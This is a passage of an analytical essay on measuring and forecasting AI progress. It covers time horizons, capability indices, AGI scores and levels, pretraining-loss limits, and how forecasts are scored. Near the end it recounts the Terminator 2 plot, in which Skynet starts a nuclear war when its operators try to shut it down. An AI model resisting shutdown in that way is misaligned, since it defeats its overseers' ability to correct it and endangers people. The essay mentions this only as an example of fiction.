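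The largest discrepancy is between test tasks and everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark estimates with internal data that OpenAI and Google had published on real tasks. At 80% success, the real-work time horizon was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. The benchmark estimates were roughly nine hours for OpenAI (33 times as long) and six hours for Google (41 times as long).

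Those exact ratios are somewhat uncertain because Naam took the benchmark figures from a conversion between two measures, not from a direct test. But the gap itself is believable, since OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. METR chose tasks with clear instructions and automatic marking to make the comparison with people fair, and much office work has neither.

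### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark stops being useful once the leading models all score close to 100%, which usually takes years but sometimes only months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to join many benchmarks into one long scale, which Epoch AI uses for its Capabilities Index.

The method gives every model m a capability C and every benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is

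score(m, b) = σ[α × (C − D)], where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ).

If a model's capability (C) equals a benchmark's difficulty (D), the predicted score is 50%. A high slope (α) means that the benchmark's questions are of similar difficulty, so scores climb quickly once a model is capable enough. Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, then found the values of C, D and α that best reproduced those scores.

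The data can't fix the scale's zero point or the size of its unit, so the researchers set both by giving a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1 to WinoGrande, the pronoun test that also appears in Metaculus's question on weakly general AI. This table shows scores predicted from their capability values for WinoGrande and for an invented harder test with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 4.

| Model | Capability | Predicted score on WinoGrande | Predicted score on the harder test |
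|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.0 | 1.40 | 80% | 1% |
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 83% | 3% |
| o3 | 2.51 | 92% | 51% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 93% | 65% |

The two tests together place all four models, although the harder test barely separates the two older models and WinoGrande barely separates the two newer ones. The formula can also estimate a model's capability from its score. If a new model scores 80% on the harder test, its capability is 2.5 + ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2) ÷ 4 ≈ 2.85, which predicts a score of 95% on WinoGrande. This depends on enough models having results on both tests, so the researchers left out any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer.

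A capability of 2.65 means little by itself. To give it a meaning, Ho and colleagues fitted a conversion to METR's results:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58).

Estimating GPT-5's time horizon from its capability gives about 180 minutes, compared with the 137 that METR measured. Capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, so models rank in largely the same order on both measures.

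The published index uses larger numbers for the same scale. Epoch AI put Google's Gemini 3 Pro at about 154 in November 2025, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. It also found that the best score had grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than in the two years before. The change came around the time companies began training models to reason at length before answering. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined. The doubling that METR found at Anthropic is a further acceleration, which began in October 2025.

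When Ho and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, it usually detected a real doubling in speed within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that had none. They recommend treating a reported acceleration as a reason to investigate further.

Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection in *General capability*. A claim that progress has doubled in speed requires a scale on which each unit always stands for the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius always stands for the same difference in temperature. Lewis argues that AI capability has no such scale. Capabilities of 0, 1 and 2 on the index correspond to WinoGrande scores of 50%, 73% and 88%. These steps are equal on the index only because the researchers chose a particular curve to relate capability to scores, and another curve would space the models differently. A real change is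 more likely when progress on several measures speeds up at around the same time, but the size of the change still depends on the scale.

A single number also doesn't show what each model is good at. Claude models did better than the index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on a benchmark that tests recognising places from images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark. A company choosing a model to write software would learn more from the coding benchmark than from the index.

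### The AGI score and its ten abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues score ten abilities separately, then add the scores. They took their list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from decades of test results. Each ability is worth up to 10 percentage points, and a total of 100% means AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
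|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 is more than a year old, so its 57% score is not a good guide to the models of late 2026. It already had full marks in mathematics, so the score could not reflect progress from that level to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This limit is deliberate, because the standard is a well-educated adult, not a great mathematician.

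The total is an ordinary average, so strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. If GPT-5 had earned full marks in everything except storing memories, it would have scored 90%, which sounds close to AGI. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) asks whether a system that cannot retain anything new from one session to the next is generally intelligent. An accountant who forgot every client overnight would lose far more than a tenth of her usefulness, because nearly all her other work depends on memory.

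Developers work around this limitation by giving models very long inputs or letting them search stored notes, which Reynolds regards as faking persistence. Whether it is fake matters more for some purposes than others. Good notes might be enough for the accountant to keep her job, but they would not help her much with a skill she could learn only by practice.

One could instead multiply the ten ability scores together and take the tenth root. This geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, so high scores elsewhere cannot make up for a missing ability. It gives both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a score of 0%, which hides the progress between them. It is also very sensitive near zero. If GPT-5 had earned a single point for memory storage, its ordinary average would have risen from 57% to 58%, and its geometric mean from 0% to about 49%.

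*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes replacing the ordinary average with a measure that accounts for how balanced the abilities are. Any such formula must specify how far strengths can compensate for weaknesses. Psychology offers no obvious answer for machines, because healthy adults do not score zero on memory. The table of ten scores is more useful than any total.

### Google DeepMind's levels

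In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed levels of AGI based on a system's performance and generality. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes their definitions of both terms. Performance is the depth of a system's abilities, or how it compares with people at a given task. Generality is the breadth of those abilities, or the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given level of performance. The approach resembles the standard levels of driving automation, which run from ordinary cars to fully self-driving ones.

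Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, summarise the levels for general systems.

| Level | Performance across most tasks |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Below level 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human |

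A narrow system can also reach a high level. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go, was at the "virtuoso" level in that one game, while the chatbots of around 2024 were general but only at the "emerging" level.

Under these levels, a few excellent results cannot make up for many poor ones the way they can in an average. Suppose one system reaches the 99th percentile on 40% of tasks and the 30th on the rest, while another reaches the 55th percentile on 80% of tasks and no higher than the 50th on the rest. The first has the higher average, about 58 compared with at most 54, but only the second is competent across most tasks.

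That example needs a list of tasks and a comparison with skilled adults on each, and the levels came with neither. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) calls the levels a first step and finds that existing benchmarks, including the AGI score, neither cover the full breadth of human cognition nor compare AI robustly with people. To address these gaps, it starts with a taxonomy of the mental abilities that an AGI should match. This moves DeepMind's approach closer to that of Hendrycks and colleagues, with more emphasis on measuring people properly.

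*Defining AI Agents* (2026) also describes Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's objection that the 2023 levels grade performance in several steps but allow only two values for generality, narrow and general. A system that can do a hundred kinds of office work is neither as narrow as AlphaGo nor fully general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose five levels of generality, based on how many tasks an agent has mastered and how varied those tasks are.

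Levels, such as the five in OpenAI's unreleased paper, are a coarser graded measure than a time horizon. They replace one threshold with several, and people can still disagree about whether a system has crossed each one.

### Professional forecasters and bots

In forecasting, graded scores show the gap between AI and humans closing. Metaculus has regularly compared its best human forecasters with AI bots on questions about the near future, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. A team of ten professionals and a team of the best bots answer the same questions, and Metaculus scores both.

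Ben Wilson reported the latest comparison in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published in December 2026. On questions from May to August, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap had been similarly small in spring 2026, down from about 20 points a year earlier.

On Metaculus's logarithmic scale, a point is usually a hundredth of a unit, so a lead of 20 points means the professionals typically gave the actual outcome e^0.20 ≈ 1.22 times as much probability as the bots did. If the bots gave it 50%, the professionals gave it 61%. With a lead of 0.26 points, the professionals would have given it 50.1%.

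The professionals were still nominally ahead in the summer, so the results don't include a date when the bots overtook them. More usefully, they show that the professionals' meaningful advantage in 2025 had almost disappeared by the following spring. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on a second benchmark, which uses different questions and different people.

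Unlike fixed tests, this measure uses new questions each round, so models cannot have seen the answers in training, and it includes a comparison with people. But it covers only one skill, and only over periods of a few months.

### Pretraining loss as a limit

OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed using a graded measure to decide how fast AI should advance. In November 2026, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki published the company's record of pretraining loss since GPT-3.5. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on December 4 with Anthropic's own record. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains what such a measure could do.

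In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. If the model always gives the correct token a probability of 25%, the loss is ln 4 ≈ 1.39. At 50%, the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. A lower loss means better predictions, and the loss of both companies' models has fallen over time.

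Pachocki proposes that companies adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to go past a limit until it could understand and monitor its AI's behaviour to an agreed standard. Loss suits this purpose in some ways because it is continuous and reflects better training methods as well as more computing power. A limit on computing power alone would miss a great deal. Kaplan says that most of the Claude models of 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

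But loss doesn't measure the effects of the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks such as writing code and solving scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could differ greatly in what they can do. A company that had reached a loss limit could keep improving its models through reinforcement learning without exceeding the limit. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, but thinks a complete system for pacing AI would have to make up for its drawbacks as a limit.

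The limits would also turn a graded measure back into a series of thresholds with consequences, and the companies would be measuring themselves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three more measures: how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators check the numbers. These measures are more closely related to concerns about AI that improves itself, but they describe a company's activity, not what its models can do.

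### Tasks, weights, ceilings and reliability

A system's measured time horizon depends largely on which tasks are chosen. METR found that time horizons were growing exponentially in several fields besides software, but that their lengths were very different. It expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. The same system could have a time horizon of a week for programming and a few minutes for some other part of a job. A list of all the tasks people do for a living would help, but someone would still have to decide how many entries to give to programming and how many to nursing.

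A graded score also depends on how its components are weighted. If memory storage counted for 30% of the AGI score and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would have scored 44% instead of the 57% it received with equal weights. Even equal weights depend on how finely the list of abilities is divided. Hendrycks and colleagues count storing and retrieving memories as two abilities, so long-term memory gets twice the weight of mathematics. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark in the Epoch index into two similar halves would double its influence without adding any questions.

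Near the top of a benchmark, tiny differences in score stand for large differences in capability. On the index's formula, raising a WinoGrande score from 99% to 99.5% takes

ln(0.995 ÷ 0.005) − ln(0.99 ÷ 0.01) ≈ 0.70

units of capability. The best models had been gaining about 0.55 units a year, so this is more than a year of progress. On a test of 1,000 questions it amounts to five answers, and some benchmarks contain enough mistakes of their own to swamp that. Harder tests solve this only for a while, and they begin with the opposite problem. When hardly any model does well on a new benchmark, researchers can't tell how difficult it is, and Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the hardest ones.

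The success rate an AI needs depends on the task, so even a perfect measurement would not determine which value matters. An AI that succeeds half the time is very useful for finding mathematical proofs if a computer can check each attempt and discard the failures, but it would be useless for running a payroll. Reliability matters even more when a task has several steps that must all succeed. An agent with an independent 80% chance of success at each of ten steps completes all ten about 11% of the time, while one with a 99% chance completes them about 90% of the time.

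The invented agent with a 50% time horizon of eight hours and k = 1 has a 99% time horizon of about five minutes. METR does not publish 99% time horizons for real models. To measure them, it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

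## What a single date loses and gains against a graded measure

Forecasters often derive an AGI date from a graded measure. They take the latest score, estimate how fast it is rising, decide what score would count as AGI, and work out when AI will reach it. The date therefore depends on both a belief about progress and a choice of definition, and readers can't separate the two from the date alone.

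### Two forecasters with almost the same date

In this invented example, the longest 50% time horizon of any AI system is now 16 hours. Clara expects it to double every four months and will call a system AGI when its time horizon reaches 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. Omar expects it to double every eight months, but his threshold is only 167 hours, about a month of work.

If the time horizon is h now and doubles every d months, then after t months it is h × 2^(t ÷ d). Setting this equal to the threshold H and solving for t gives

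t = d × log₂(H ÷ h).

The logarithm is the number of doublings still needed. Clara needs log₂(2,000 ÷ 16) ≈ 7.0 of them, which take about 28 months. Omar needs log₂(167 ÷ 16) ≈ 3.4, which take about 27 months.

Clara's and Omar's dates agree, but Clara expects a time horizon of 128 hours a year from now and Omar expects 45. A company deciding how much work to give AI agents next year would plan very differently depending on which of them it believed.

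Two forecasters can also agree about every future time horizon and still give different dates. Suppose Omar comes to share Clara's view that time horizons double every four months, but keeps his own threshold. His date is now about 14 months away, and hers is 14 months after that.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts include a real case of this mixture. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder (AC), an AI that could replace an AI company's coding staff, moved about a year and a half earlier. The group said he had shortened his estimate of the time horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and lowered the time horizon an AC would need from three years to one. Dividing the threshold by three removes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 doublings, or six to nine months at those rates, so the lower threshold may account for a sizeable part of the change. The true share is probably smaller,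 because the full model assumes that later doublings take less time. Lifland's date moved about as far, and the group mentioned no change to his threshold.

Forecasters also have to choose a starting value. In February 2026, the best model had a time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks, but Cotra thought agents' time horizon already exceeded 100 hours on extremely well-specified software tasks, such as writing a C compiler. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* likewise treats software tasks that are easy to check as a separate category. If the time horizon doubles every four months, starting from 100 hours instead of 12 makes the forecast date about a year earlier.

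Cotra also doubts that very long time horizons mean much. Few tasks take a year in the way that fixing one bug takes an hour, because people can usually divide a large software project into pieces that take a few weeks. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, teams of them might make progress on projects of any size. She doesn't expect this to work completely, since dividing up a project well is itself a long task. But if it mostly works, AI's time horizon could go from 167 hours to 2,000 very quickly, and the difference between Clara's and Omar's thresholds would hardly matter.

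### Waiting for the threshold

Clara and Omar can start checking their beliefs about progress long before either expects AGI. One measurement after four months might be too noisy to show who is right, but after a year their forecasts differ by a factor of almost three, while both would still expect the answer to "Has AGI arrived?" to be no.

Cotra's forecasts for 2026 show how quickly a graded measure can expose a mistake. In January she forecast 24 hours for the end of the year. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 came out a month later, and she decided 24 hours was much too low. Her new guess was over 100 hours, if METR could still measure it. METR's November figure of about a working week suggests she overcorrected, though METR had changed its tasks by then.

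In January she had also given a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of the year. Other forecasters told her this seemed a bit high, but after Opus 4.6 it felt about right to her again. AI research was not fully automated in either month, so she had to rely on indirect evidence and her own impressions.

A yes-or-no answer also treats a near miss the same as no progress. Suppose the longest time horizon after 28 months is 1,900 hours. Clara's threshold is 2,000 hours, so the answer is no, just as it would be if the time horizon had stayed at 16 hours. At the rate she expected, AI would reach the threshold about nine days later.

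People who agree about what AI can do may still argue over whether it has reached the threshold. Toner notes that serious people claimed AGI had arrived in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still thought it was a decade or more away.

Defining the threshold as a number does not always prevent such arguments. One threshold in Anthropic's safety policy is met when AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two documents that the company issued a day apart in November. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 stated that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". A filing for investors stated that Anthropic had met it, based on the company's rate of progress and "what we expect from future models". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because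 the system card is about a single model and the filing is about the company's research as a whole.

The measurements could not have settled the question anyway, because METR's plausible range for Anthropic's progress, 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, includes values both below and above two. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. When the evidence is this uncertain, a range is a more accurate answer than yes or no.

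### How much information a split loses

Statisticians can calculate how much information a researcher loses by splitting a scale in two. Suppose test scores explain 16% of the variation in people's salaries. If a researcher records only whether each person scored above or below average, that simpler variable explains only about 10%.

Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, worked out the loss for two normally distributed variables, which follow the familiar bell curve. Let y be the height of the standard normal curve at the cut, and p the share of people on one side of it. Splitting one variable multiplies its correlation with the other by

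e = y ÷ √[p × (1 − p)].

For a cut at the mean, y is 0.399 and p is 0.5, so e is about 0.798. The share of variation that one variable explains in another is the square of their correlation, so the split keeps 0.798² ≈ 0.637 of the explained variation and loses about 36%. Cuts further from the mean lose more.

| Where the researcher splits the scale | Explained variation lost |
|---|---|
| At the mean | 36% |
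| 0.5 standard deviations from the mean | 42% |
| 1 standard deviation from the mean | 56% |
| 1.5 standard deviations from the mean | 73% |

A researcher can make up for the loss by collecting much more data. In one of Cohen's examples, a study that needed 84 people with the full scale needed 133 after a split at the mean.

These percentages do not apply directly to AGI forecasts, which are not correlations across many normally distributed cases. But an AGI threshold above every existing system is an extreme case of a cut far from the mean. If GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra are both labeled "not AGI", the label does not show how they differ.

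### Scoring a whole distribution of dates

A forecast that gives probabilities for many dates keeps much more information than an answer about a single deadline. Anna and Ben, the invented forecasters from the start, both had a median date of 2035. If someone asked them only whether AGI would arrive by the end of 2035, both would answer 50%, and each would get a Brier score of 0.25 (0 is perfect) whether or not it arrived.

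Their full forecasts allow a better comparison. Suppose AGI arrives in 2037 and someone scores each forecaster as if they had answered five separate questions.

| Has AGI arrived by the end of… | Answer | Anna's probability | Anna's score | Ben's probability | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | No | 10% | 0.010 | 30% | 0.090 |
| 2035 | No | 50% | 0.250 | 50% | 0.250 |
| 2040 | Yes | 85% | 0.023 | 55% | 0.203 |
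| 2050 | Yes | 95% | 0.003 | 65% | 0.123 |
| 2070 | Yes | 98% | 0.000 | 80% | 0.040 |
| **Average** | | | **0.057** | | **0.141** |

Anna does much better because she put more of her probability near 2037. Adding up the scores for every possible deadline, instead of five, gives the continuous ranked probability score. This score gives some credit for near misses, whereas Metaculus's logarithmic score depends only on the probability a forecaster gave to the actual date.

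The first row also shows that people can score part of a date forecast before AGI arrives. If 2030 ends without AGI, Anna is already ahead of Ben. But until AGI arrives, every such score favours whoever expected it later, so someone who thinks it will never arrive has a perfect record until it does. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* calls another distortion "Dead people can't get paid". A forecaster who expects AGI to kill everyone soon after it arrives gains nothing by predicting the date correctly.

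A distribution of dates can show how fast someone expects progress to be, but only if the threshold is known. Suppose Clara gives a 10% chance of reaching 2,000 hours within 21 months and a 90% chance within 42. Her threshold is seven doublings away, so these dates imply doubling times of three and six months.

### The advantages of a date

A date makes a forecast easier to disprove. If Clara's 28 months pass and the longest time horizon is 100 hours, her forecast was wrong, whereas "AI will keep getting better" is almost impossible to disprove.

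In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that forecasters end up asking very narrow questions because they prefer yes-or-no questions with clear answers. He would rather compare worldviews by collecting many predictions from each and using human judgement to decide which fits reality better. This could test broad claims, such as his view that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop, but it would also make it easier for both sides to claim that events had proved them right.

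Dates are also easier to compare over many years. AI Impacts could ask about HLMI in 2016 and again in 2023, but few AI benchmarks last that long. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* finds that leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years of release. Others change while people are forecasting them. Epoch AI notes that a July 2025 update to OSWorld, a computer-use test, changed most of its tasks after people had forecast its score for that year.

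Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined how much such changes matter. For the seven AI systems with time horizons on both the first version of METR's task set and its successor, a doubling on the old version corresponded to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. A doubling time of four months on the old version would therefore become about 3.3 months on the new one, with no change in AI. Costa also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit came from METR, so an error in its method could affect most of the evidence.

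The wording of a survey question is easier to keep the same, but its meaning can still change. A researcher's idea of "every task" may well be different after several years of using chatbots.

Anyone can understand a year, while a time horizon at 80% success takes a paragraph to explain. Researchers sometimes split scales into categories for much the same reason. Iacobucci, Posavac and colleagues (2014) cite easier analysis and clearer communication as motives. Cohen thought convenience didn't justify splitting a scale once researchers had methods that used all of it, but he was writing for people who could use those methods.

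Forecasters can sometimes make a number clearer without losing information. In March 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute converted the Brier scores on its ForecastBench leaderboard to a scale on which always guessing even odds scores 50% and perfect foresight scores 100%. The conversion did not change the rankings, as Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* explains.

### Decisions that need a yes or a no

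Many decisions are themselves yes or no. Suppose a college can spend 1 million euros on a new course. The course will bring in 1.25 million unless AGI arrives by the end of 2030, in which case it will bring in nothing. If p is the chance of AGI by then, the course is worth running when

(1 − p) × 1.25 > 1,

which means when p is below 20%. Anna's 10% is a reason to go ahead, and Ben's 30% is a reason not to. The college doesn't need the rest of their forecasts, and their shared median of 2035 would be no help at all.

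A forecast that the time horizon will reach 128 hours wouldn't help the college either, until somebody decided how long a time horizon would make the course worthless. A graded forecast needs a threshold before anyone can act on it. Someone also has to choose the numbers for the loss limits that Kaplan discusses, which are supposed to help companies avoid AI that improves itself without human oversight.

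*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends that governments choose such thresholds in advance. It suggests rethinking any plan that assumes a late AGI date once AI can complete weeks-long software projects by itself or has largely automated more than half of AI research. Officials can prepare for these thresholds without agreeing on whether either counts as AGI.

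Cotra pressed Narayanan on a much more dangerous threshold, asking whether he would support pausing AI development if a trial showed that AI could guide random high-school students through making smallpox. He hoped that tests would show how close AI was getting, so that governments could respond gradually, for example by screening the materials needed to make a virus. When she asked him to suppose that the first trial already showed this ability, he could see a case for some kind of pause if the evidence was compelling and a pause would keep the ability from attackers. Narayanan wanted continuous measures mainly as a warning, and a warning is most useful when people have already decided what they would do if a measure reached a given level.

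### Could a clairvoyant answer the question?

Decision analysts test whether a question is clear enough to forecast by considering whether an imaginary clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it means. The clairvoyant knows every fact about the future, including every newspaper article and instrument reading, but has no judgement.

| Question | Could the clairvoyant answer it? |
|---|---|
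| When will AI match people across most cognitive work? | No. She would have to ask which people, which work and how much of it |
| When will a company first officially announce that it has achieved AGI? | Yes, from the announcements, if the rules define "officially" |
| When will most of a named panel agree that AGI exists? | Yes, from the panel's answers |
| What is the longest 50% time horizon that METR will have published by the end of 2027? | Yes, from METR's website |

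A question can pass the test without being worth asking. Rethink Priorities distinguishes ambiguous questions from misaligned ones, which may have a clear answer but measure something other than what people wanted to know. The question about a company's announcement passes the test, but its answer depends partly on marketing.

Questions about graded measures can also fail the test. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* allows for changes to METR's tasks during the year if the new set is a "clear successor" of "comparable difficulty". The clairvoyant has no judgement, so she could not decide whether a new set qualified. This became a practical problem when METR added much longer tasks in November.

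### Forecasting a measure on a fixed date

The simplest way to combine a date with a graded measure is to fix the date and ask forecasters what the score will be. AI Digest did this for the end of 2025 in a survey that 421 people answered. Epoch AI published the results for five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
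| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasts were good, especially given that OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3, while the survey was open. Some respondents also gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result, and between 70% and 87% of these ranges did, depending on the benchmark. Respondents did worse on the combined annualised revenue of three AI companies, which was $30.4 billion compared with a median forecast of $16 billion.

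The survey's yes-or-no questions were less informative. The median forecast gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for biological and similar weapons from medium to high, and OpenAI did raise it. That forecast may have been poor, but one outcome can't show this, because events with a 30% chance happen three times in ten. The revenue forecast, by contrast, was clearly too low, by almost half. The question of whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion was never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category.

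The same people had a median date of 2030 for HLMI. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* remarks that, since they were about right on benchmarks, this would "naively" suggest that HLMI is on track for 2030. The formula shows why the inference is weak. Good benchmark forecasts are evidence that people understand how fast scores are rising, but not that they have chosen the right threshold. People who expected HLMI after 2030 forecast the benchmarks just as well. (The organisers also describe the threshold differently. Epoch AI's version of HLMI covers every task, seemingly including robotics, while the AI Futures Project's covers only cognitive tasks.)

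The tournament in which forecasters gave dates for Metaculus-style tests and for Bostrom's verdict also included shorter-term questions, 38 of which now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants underestimated AI progress, including on three language-model benchmarks, and that superforecasters underestimated it most. Since superforecasters had also given later dates than the experts, this is some reason to think their dates were too late.

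### Several thresholds, and the trend itself

Clara and Omar would have noticed their disagreement at once if each had published a date for both thresholds.

| Threshold | Clara's date | Omar's date |
|---|---|---|
| 167 hours | 14 months from now | 27 months from now |
| 2,000 hours | 28 months from now | 56 months from now |

Readers could also work out the doubling times, because the two thresholds are about 3.6 doublings apart. Clara allows just over 14 months for those doublings, or four months each, while Omar allows almost 29, or eight months each.

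For her ten predictions for 2026, Cotra chose two tasks in each of five categories, one that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and one with about a 20% chance (*Hurtling through 2026*, 2026). If AI can do the first but not the second, her sense of the pace was roughly right. A single task would show only whether AI was above or below one level.

Comparing several answers can also reveal inconsistencies. In spring 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected the 80% time horizon to rise from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, doubling about every seven months. But the median date for reaching eight hours was 2030. That is only 1.2 more doublings, so each would have to take about two and a half to three years. Comparing medians is only a rough check, but the difference is very large. Some experts may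 have expected a sharp slowdown after 2026, but others probably never compared their two answers. Survey designers could calculate the doubling times implied by respondents' answers and ask whether they meant them.

A more direct approach is to ask for the doubling time itself, as the Manifold question does. At one point its 63 traders put the median just under four months. This estimate requires no view about what counts as AGI, so readers can put it into the formula with whatever threshold they prefer. They still have to choose a threshold, which can be the hardest part. Lifland and colleagues added coding uplift to their model partly because they were unsure what time horizon would be enough for an AC, or whether any finite horizon would be.

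### Conditional questions

A conditional question asks how likely something is if something else happens first. It can show whether a forecaster thinks a graded measure has anything to do with AGI. Suppose two people both give AGI a 35% chance by 2030, and both give even odds that the longest time horizon will pass 100 hours by the end of 2027. One would raise her forecast to 60% if it did and lower it to 10% if it did not. This fits her overall figure, because

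0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%.

Two forecasters can agree about the date and the measure but respond differently to METR's results. One would change her forecast, while the other would stay at 35% either way because he thinks time horizons are poor evidence about AGI.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends conditional questions because an official who knows only that an event has a 20% chance of happening learns little about whether a particular policy would make it more or less likely. Forecasters could instead estimate how the expected date of AGI would change under different levels of investment or different diplomatic agreements. Only one of these futures will happen, though, so nobody can score the forecasts for the others.

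## Whether the single date carries over the story of a machine that wakes up

In *Terminator 2* (1991), a robot from the future explains that Skynet, a military computer network, "becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. eastern time, August 29th". (The year is 1997, and the wording is from the Terminator Wiki, a fan site.) AGI forecasts don't specify the minute, but the Metaculus median for general AI includes a day of the month, and Musser has already compared the release of GPT-6 Astra to Skynet's date. Forecasters may have taken the single date from fiction, or the resemblance may exist only because any event with a date looks a little like a scene in a film.

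### Five features of the awakening plot

The awakening plot is the story in which one machine becomes a mind at one moment, and everything changes from then on. It has five features:

1. **One machine.** A particular system wakes up, and the others stay as they were.
2. **One moment.** The change happens at an instant, or close to it.
3. **A change in kind.** The machine gains something it entirely lacked, usually consciousness or a will of its own.
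4. **Immediate recognition.** People know at once what has happened.
5. **Before and after.** The event divides history in two.

*Terminator 2* has all five. Skynet goes online on August 4 and learns rapidly for 25 days before it becomes self-aware. Its operators notice, panic and try to shut it down, and it starts a nuclear war that kills three billion people.

Robert Heinlein's novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966) fits the plot less neatly. Mike, the computer that runs a lunar colony's telephones, air and water, keeps receiving extra hardware until it has one and a half times as many artificial neurons as a human brain has real ones. Then it "woke up", but nobody knows when, and Mike has no memory of it. The repairman who narrates the story begins to suspect it when Mike answers a question oddly. He tries a hundred test questions and gets two unexpected answers, but by the time he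 gets home he has talked himself out of it. Within a week he is certain, but he tells no one, partly out of a habit of minding his own business. He has also imagined reporting to the authorities that their main computer has come alive, and put the idea aside. About a year later, the colony is running much as before.

Mike, Heinlein's computer, has three possible arrival dates: when he woke, which nobody recorded, when he gave his first odd answer, and when the repairman became sure he was awake. Like Skynet, he is a single machine that changes in kind, but his awakening is harder to date because nobody recognized it immediately.

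### Vinge's range of years

The clearest link between the awakening plot and a dated forecast is a paper by Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who also worked in the mathematics department of San Diego State University. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, written for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He described four ways such intelligence could arise: developers could build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent, large computer networks could "wake up", people could become closely linked with computers, or the human brain could be improved biologically.

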